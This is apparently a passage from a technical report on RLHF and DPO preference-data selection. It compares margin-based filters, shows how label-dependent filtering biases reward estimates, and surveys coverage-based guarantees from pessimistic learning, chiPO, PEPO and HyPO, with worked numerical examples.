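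Deng and colleagues tested the three regions separately by training Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 UltraFeedback comparisons from each. With the regions defined by the implicit margin, the win rate on an older version of AlpacaEval was 89.8% for the most positive comparisons, 77.1% for those near zero and 37.0% for the most negative. Random selection reached 82.9%. The training loss fell about as quickly on the most negative comparisons as on the most positive, and stayed higher on those near zero. So the model learned the opposite preference from the most negative comparisons, rather than struggling to learn from them.

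This makes it more surprising that Qi and colleagues' rule works at all. It may work partly because of how much data they keep. On SHP, a dataset of 385,000 human judgements, keeping the 5% of comparisons with the lowest gaps gave a RewardBench accuracy of 62.8%, keeping the lowest 10% gave 70.6%, and using the whole dataset gave 70.1%. Even 5% is about 19,000 comparisons, so a lack of data probably isn't the only reason for the poor result. The comparisons with the most negative gaps seem to do harm here too, and the next 5% seem to make up for it.

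The selectors also differ in their training data. Deng and colleagues trained their small model on the dataset it scored, while Qi and colleagues used a selector trained on other preference data. A negative gap is therefore more likely to indicate a labelling error in Deng and colleagues' setup, since in Qi and colleagues' it may only reflect a difference between the preferences in the two datasets. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between implicit margins and those of the external reward model, so the lowest 10% under two selectors may overlap little. However, Qi and colleagues got similar accuracy, between 74.9% and 75.9%, with three different selectors, though none had been trained on the dataset it scored.

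Choosing comparisons by large margins from a single selector was also unreliable. On summaries of Reddit posts, random selection reached a win rate of 46.5%, compared with 30.8% for selecting the largest implicit margins, 66.3% for selecting the largest external margins and 83.3% for BeeS. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, selecting the largest external margins did slightly worse than random selection.

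Label noise could reconcile the two rules, because a comparison whose label disagrees with a good selector is informative if the label is right and harmful if it is wrong. Qi and colleagues' largest gain for reward models was on Skywork, but their gains for DPO don't follow the same pattern. Neither group measured how often the labels were wrong. Collecting several new human labels for the comparisons with the lowest gaps could test whether noise explains the difference.

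*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) proposes a different metric. Training on 30,000 comparisons selected with it beat training on the full UltraFeedback data by 2.3 points on AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate. But the selection included newly generated comparisons, so the result doesn't settle whether larger or smaller margins are better.

### When the label decides what stays

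Both rules can distort reward estimates, and better benchmark scores can hide this. Suppose raters prefer response A to response B 70% of the time, and the developer has 100 labels for this comparison, 70 for A and 30 for B. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward gap is ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85. If a selector gives A the higher reward and the developer drops every label with a negative margin, the 30 labels for B disappear, leaving only the 70 for A. A larger gap always fits these remaining labels better, so the estimate grows without limit.

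A penalty on the weights keeps the estimate finite but doesn't make it correct. With a penalty of half the squared gap, the estimated gap from the 70 remaining labels is 3.1, which implies that raters prefer A 96% of the time. Collecting more data moves this estimate further from the truth, to 4.9 with ten times as many labels and 6.9 with a hundred times as many. Without the filter, the same penalty gives 0.81 for 100 labels and 0.84 for 1,000.

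The small-gap rule produces the opposite error. With the same selector, the 30 labels for B have the smallest gaps, so a developer who keeps 30% of the labels keeps only those, and the fitted reward favours B without limit. Keeping 50% leaves 30 labels for B and 20 for A, which gives a fitted gap of −0.41.

Most datasets have only one label per comparison, but the same thing happens across comparisons with similar feature differences. The bounds in this report assume that a selected label favours A with probability σ(⟨θ*, b⟩). If the selection depended on the label, that probability is different, and no amount of data corrects the difference.

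Deng and colleagues rely on large margins to inflate the estimate and offset the shrinkage caused by noise. They add that the developer needs regularization or early stopping when the selected labels are perfectly separable. But the rule doesn't ensure that the inflation equals the shrinkage. If 10% of the labels in the example were flipped by mistake, A would win 66% of the time and the fitted gap would be 0.66. Dropping the labels for B would replace this mild underestimate with an unbounded overestimate. The filter also can't distinguish a mistaken label from one given by a rater who really prefers B.

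None of this has to lower a win rate. If most people prefer A, a model that always produces A will do well on AlpacaEval, however exaggerated its reward for A is. The exaggeration causes losses when the model has to weigh one quality against another. In the first section's example, the true weights were 0.6 for detail and 0.7 for plain wording. Suppose the selector can judge detail but not plain wording, so the filter drops only labels that go against detail. With 100 labels on detail, the fitted weight for detail rises to about 3.0, while the weight for plain wording stays near 0.7. The developer again picks the detailed response over the plainer one and loses 0.30.

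Filters like these are common. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) lists filtering by GPT-4's scores and by an external reward model among the usual strategies. A simple check is to swap the label of one comparison and see whether its score changes. Several kinds of rule pass the check or can be corrected:

- Designs that use only the features, such as ODPO and Dope, never see the label.
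- Rules based on the absolute gap give a comparison the same score whichever response won. They can favour either small or large gaps, provided the selector was trained on other labels.
- ADPO+ weights comparisons by σ′(u), which is the same for u and −u. The label still has a slight influence through θ̂, which the developer can remove by fitting θ̂ to one part of the data and selecting from the rest.
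- A rule that does depend on the label can select at random with known probabilities. If the developer keeps every label for A and a random third of those for B, counting each kept label for B three times restores the 70–30 split on average.

The last correction is impossible for a rule that always drops particular labels, as BeeS does with negative margins. The developer would have to give infinite weight to comparisons that are no longer in the data.

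## Promising less: competing only with what the data cover

Even careful selection from labelled comparisons can't add information about responses that the comparisons leave out. Under the sixth relaxation, the learner therefore only has to match policies whose responses the data represent well.

### A promise that depends on the target

Researchers measure how well the data represent a target policy π by its single-policy concentrability,

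C = Σ π(y|x)² / π_D(y|x), averaged over prompts,

where π_D(y|x) is the share of y among the labelled responses to x, and the sum runs over all responses. C is 1 if the target writes responses in the same proportions as the data. A policy that always gives a response that makes up 1% of the data has a C of 100, and one that gives a response missing from the data has an infinite C. (The C of Kim and colleagues compared variances of features instead of probabilities. In the analogy example, both measures come to about 1,000 if the policies differ in nothing else.)

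With n labels, the typical guarantee is that the trained policy's average reward, excluding the distance penalty, falls short of the target's by at most a constant times √(C/n). If the constant is 1, 10,000 labels limit the shortfall to 0.1 when C = 100 and to 1 when C = 10,000. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy meets the second limit.

The strongest form of the guarantee holds for every target at once. Suppose the reference policy generated the data and has an average reward of 0.40. A cautious improvement has 0.55 with C = 100, and an ambitious one has 0.90 with C = 10,000. With 10,000 labels, the lower bound on the trained policy's average reward is 0.39 from the reference policy, 0.45 from the cautious improvement and −0.10 from the ambitious one, so the cautious improvement gives the best bound. With a million labels, the ambitious one does, at 0.80.

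Methods that treat the fitted reward as correct depend on all-policy concentrability, the largest C of any policy that training could reach. A single response missing from the data can make this coefficient infinite, even if the target would never produce that response.

C is also harder to keep small than these examples suggest, because it multiplies across tokens. If the sum for each token is 1.05, regardless of the preceding tokens, then C for a 200-token response is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

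### Rating policies by their worst case

A pessimistic learner can have a guarantee that depends only on the target's C. Such a learner rates each policy by the lowest average reward consistent with the data, then picks the policy with the highest rating.

Suppose raters compare answers A and B to the sky question 1,600 times and choose A 55% of the time. The fitted reward of A is 0.20 above B's, with a margin of error of about 0.10. No rater has seen a third answer, D. The reward model still gives D a score, which depends partly on the model's random starting weights and happens to be 0.50 above B's. A developer who trusts the fitted rewards picks D. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the data allow D to be anywhere from 1 below B to 1 above it. A pessimistic developer compares the lowest rewards the data allow, which relative to B are 0.10 for A, 0 for B and −1 for D, and picks A. If A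 is really 0.20 better than B and D is 0.60 worse, this avoids a loss of 0.80.

Errors like D's are common in practice because training searches over so many responses. If a thousand unseen responses are equally good and their fitted rewards have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest fitted reward is too high by nearly 1 on average.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, brought pessimism from offline reinforcement learning to learning rewards from comparisons. They assume a linear reward and rate a policy with average features ψ(π) by

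ℓ(π) = ⟨θ̂, ψ(π) − v⟩ − f · √((ψ(π) − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(ψ(π) − v)).

Σ is the design matrix per label, and f is the margin of error of θ̂, which shrinks like √(d/n). The vector v is a reference point, like answer B above, which the rating needs because labels reveal only differences in reward.

Let r(π) be the true average reward, also measured from v. The loss of the chosen policy π̂ against a target π* is

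[r(π*) − ℓ(π*)] + [ℓ(π*) − ℓ(π̂)] + [ℓ(π̂) − r(π̂)].

The middle bracket can't be positive, because π̂ has the highest rating. The last can't be positive as long as the ratings are lower bounds. That leaves only the uncertainty about the target. ODPO's regret bound, by contrast, needed the uncertainty to be small for every feature difference in the pool, since the developer might pick any response. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor on every problem with the same limit on the target's uncertainty.

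They use an example with four responses to show what happens without pessimism. Raters compare responses 1 and 2 n − 1 times, and responses 2 and 3 once.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |

The data compare responses 2 and 3 only once, and no other comparison reveals the first weight. The rater picks the worse of the two with probability 27%, which makes the fitted first weight positive. The developer then usually picks response 1 or 2 and loses at least 1. The expected loss therefore stays above 0.1 however large n is.

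The pessimistic rating deducts a lot from responses 1 and 2 because the first weight depends on one label. Response 4 differs from response 3 only in the second feature, which the other n − 1 labels measure well. With enough labels, the pessimistic learner therefore rejects a response that raters saw n − 1 times and picks one they never saw. When responses share features, how often each one appears in the data is a poor measure of coverage.

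*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the approach beyond linear rewards and also competes with any target that the data cover. But both methods must build a confidence set for the reward and then search it for the worst case, an approach that *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) describes as not scalable for language models.

### χPO changes one function in DPO

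Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace the confidence set with a penalty on the χ² divergence between the policy π and the reference policy π₀. When π₀ generated the labelled responses, C is the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over responses from π, which equals this divergence up to constants. The penalty therefore limits C itself, which determines how reliable the fitted reward is for π.

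Their method, χPO, adds this penalty to the usual KL penalty. The same algebra that leads to DPO then gives

r(x,y) = β · φ(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x, with φ(z) = z + log z.

DPO uses log z instead of φ(z). The only other change to the loss is a limit of ±2R on the difference between the two implicit rewards, if rewards lie between 0 and R. The logarithm has to stay because a χ² penalty alone can push a probability to exactly zero, where the formula for the reward no longer holds.

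KL regularization alone is too weak to control errors on rare responses. Suppose all responses are equally good, but the fitted reward overrates one by 0.7, and the reference policy produces that response once in a million times. With β = 0.05, DPO multiplies its odds by e^(0.7/0.05), about 1.2 million, so it becomes 55% of the policy's output. Under χPO, z + log z rises from 1 to 15, where z is the response's probability divided by its probability under the reference policy. This makes z about 12.5, so the policy produces the response once in 80,000 times. More generally, KL regularization lets a response become up to e^(R/β) times as likely, whereas the limit under χPO is of order 1 + R/β.

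The χPO guarantee has three terms. Leaving out constants, they are

√(C/n) + βC + 1/(βn).

The second term is the reward lost by staying close to the reference policy, and the third is the loss from trusting an inaccurate fit. The best β is 1/√(Cn), which makes the whole sum of order √(C/n). For C = 100 and n = 10,000, this β is 0.001. But a developer who doesn't know which target to aim for doesn't know C. Setting β to 1/√n instead gives a bound of order C/√n, which is 1 in this example instead of 0.1. Huang and colleagues prove that, when the policies come from a class of reward models, some β achieves √(C/n) for every target at once. They don't know how to find this β from data.

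In one constructed problem, χPO's loss falls like 1/√n with a suitable β, while DPO's falls no faster than 1/log n with any β. Going from 10,000 labels to a million divides the first rate by ten but reduces the second by only a third. DPO overfits when β is small and hardly improves on the reference policy when β is large, and no value in between avoids both problems.

The constants in the guarantee are large, since they include a factor of e^(2R) and the logarithm of the number of policies in the class. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters, that logarithm is about 89 billion if every setting of the parameters counts as a policy. The theorem is therefore useful for comparing methods, but not for predicting the loss of a real model.

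The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows average win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, which uses DPO's usual setting, the difference is well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO's best result is hardly better than DPO's best, but χPO degrades far less under bad settings, so its benefit here is protection against mistakes in tuning.

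### When another model wrote the responses

χPO's guarantee requires the reference policy to have written the labelled responses. This is false for UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, drop this requirement. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into a few equal parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each. It then gives every response the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, after an adjustment that puts the policies on a common scale. A response that looks good in only one part of the data, perhaps by chance, gets a low probability.

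Trained on UltraFeedback, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat its starting version on AlpacaEval 76.1% of the time with PEPO and 70.7% with χPO. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. Each score comes from the method's best pass over the data, which inflates all the scores.

The proof covers only finite lists of prompts and responses without shared features. Its bound on the number of labels grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses. For 10,000 prompts with the same twelve possible responses, this product is 1.44 million, and the bound is higher still, even when C = 1. Barla and colleagues leave open whether a DPO-like method can combine an unknown data source with general classes of policies.

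Pessimism may not always be necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees for a greedy policy, which does not subtract a penalty for uncertainty and needs less computation than a pessimistic one. These guarantees also depend on how well the data cover the relevant policies, so the choice of comparisons still matters.

### Fresh responses without fresh labels

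DPO is supposed to keep the model near the reference policy, but it measures the distance only on labelled responses. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that this isn't enough when the data cover only some of the responses. Their counterexample has three possible responses, and the reference policy generates only the first two.

Suppose the reference policy writes each of two equally good responses half the time. If β = 0.1 and DPO's implicit reward is just 0.01 too low for both, the trained policy gives each a probability of 0.5 · e^(−0.1), or 45.2%. The remaining 9.5% goes to a third response, which no rater has judged. The reference policy never writes that response, so the trained policy's KL divergence from it is infinite. Real language models give every response some probability, so their divergence is finite, but it can still be very large.

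Song and colleagues show that DPO needs the reference policy to cover every possible policy. RLHF with a separate reward model needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence from the reference policy, because RLHF measures the KL penalty on the model's own responses. If the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, the trained policy's divergence from the reference policy can't exceed 2R′/β.

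This limit is still loose. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, it is 20, which allows a policy that always gives a response the reference policy gives with a probability of two in a billion. Song and colleagues conjecture that covering the target policy alone isn't enough for RLHF with a KL penalty.

Their hybrid method, HyPO, adds the missing check to DPO. At each step it computes the DPO loss on labelled comparisons, has the current model write new responses, and measures log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] on them. The update then lowers the probability of responses that the model writes much more often than the reference policy would. This requires no new labels or reward model.

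On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for DPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 30.7% for HyPO and 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the starting model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

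Fresh responses can show that a model has drifted towards text the raters never judged, and training can then reverse the drift, but the responses can't show whether that text is any good. In the example with answers A, B and D, HyPO would detect that the model often writes D and make D less likely, whether D is the best answer or the worst. Its KL penalty also has the weakness that χPO is meant to fix.

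HyPO still scores below PPO on the Reddit summaries, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separately learned reward may generalize better. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) reports supporting evidence from controlled experiments, where an explicit preference model was a key reason iterative methods beat offline ones. HyPO has no such model, so fresh responses alone wouldn't give it this advantage.

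### The loss function and the source of the responses

In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) analyse DPO and many of its variants together. They bound the distance between the trained policy and the best policy attainable with a given loss function. The bound depends on the curvature of the loss and on how well the labelled responses cover that best policy.

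Curvature matters because a flat loss barely changes when the policy is wrong. The curvature of DPO's logistic loss is σ′, which is small when the reward gap is large. IPO, a variant of DPO, uses a squared loss, whose curvature is constant. In a small summarization experiment, IPO did better than DPO, as the theory predicts. Leaving the reference policy out of the loss made results slightly but consistently worse.

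The squared loss has its own drawback, because its guarantee assumes that the chance of winning rises linearly with the difference in reward. Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The squared loss's target gaps are then proportional to 0.46 between neighbours and 0.76 between the best and the worst. No policy can fit all three, because the two smaller gaps add up to 0.92 rather than 0.76.

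Agarwal and colleagues measure coverage by comparing the average squared error in a policy's log-probabilities on the best policy's responses with the same error on the responses in the data. Their coefficient is the largest possible ratio of the first error to the second. As in the four-response example, the data can cover a response that never appears in them, provided that the model can't be wrong about it without also being wrong about responses that do appear. The choice of which responses to label therefore affects the guarantee as much as the choice of loss.

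### Coverage as the selector's job

Under all these guarantees, the developer can influence coverage before ordering any labels. Apart from the common factor f, the deduction of Zhu and colleagues depends on the design matrix and not on individual labels. A developer can therefore compute its relative size for any candidate response and change the selection if the deduction is too large. Their bound also holds for comparisons chosen in advance, whereas χPO's theorem assumes that both responses are independent draws from the reference policy. A developer who selects comparisons with ODPO and then trains with χPO therefore loses χPO's guarantee.

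But the developer should cover the policy that training aims for, which is unknown until the labels arrive. Suppose a prompt has twelve responses, each with its own reward, and the target policy always gives the best one. Spreading labels evenly gives C = 12 whichever response is best. If the developer guesses that the best is among four of the responses and labels only those, C is 4 when the guess is right and infinite when it is wrong. Splitting the labels equally between the guess and an even spread, as a developer might with an unreliable proxy, makes C 6 when the guess is right and 24 when it is wrong. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to C, so this mixture needs half as many labels as the even spread in the first case and twice as many in the second.

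Designs that spread labels over the whole pool make the guess unnecessary. With a large enough budget, they leave little uncertainty about any response in the pool, so pessimism changes few choices. Pessimism matters more when the budget is small or training can produce responses unlike any in the pool.

Pessimism avoids responses that the data cover poorly, so it can miss good ones. If D is really 0.50 better than B, the developer who picks A loses 0.30, and further labels on A and B would not correct this. The same applies to χPO when the one-in-a-million response is 0.7 better than the others. The guarantee of doing almost as well as the reference policy is of little use if that policy is poor. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) makes a similar objection to offline preference training in general, arguing that staying close to poor data is too conservative.

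A developer who can still buy labels should seek out uncertainty instead of avoiding it. Zhu and colleagues point out that active learning would compare the pairs whose feature differences past data cover worst, which is the label-free rule from the linear problem. The large uncertainty about D rules it out when the developer chooses a final policy, but is a good reason to send D to raters while there is budget left.
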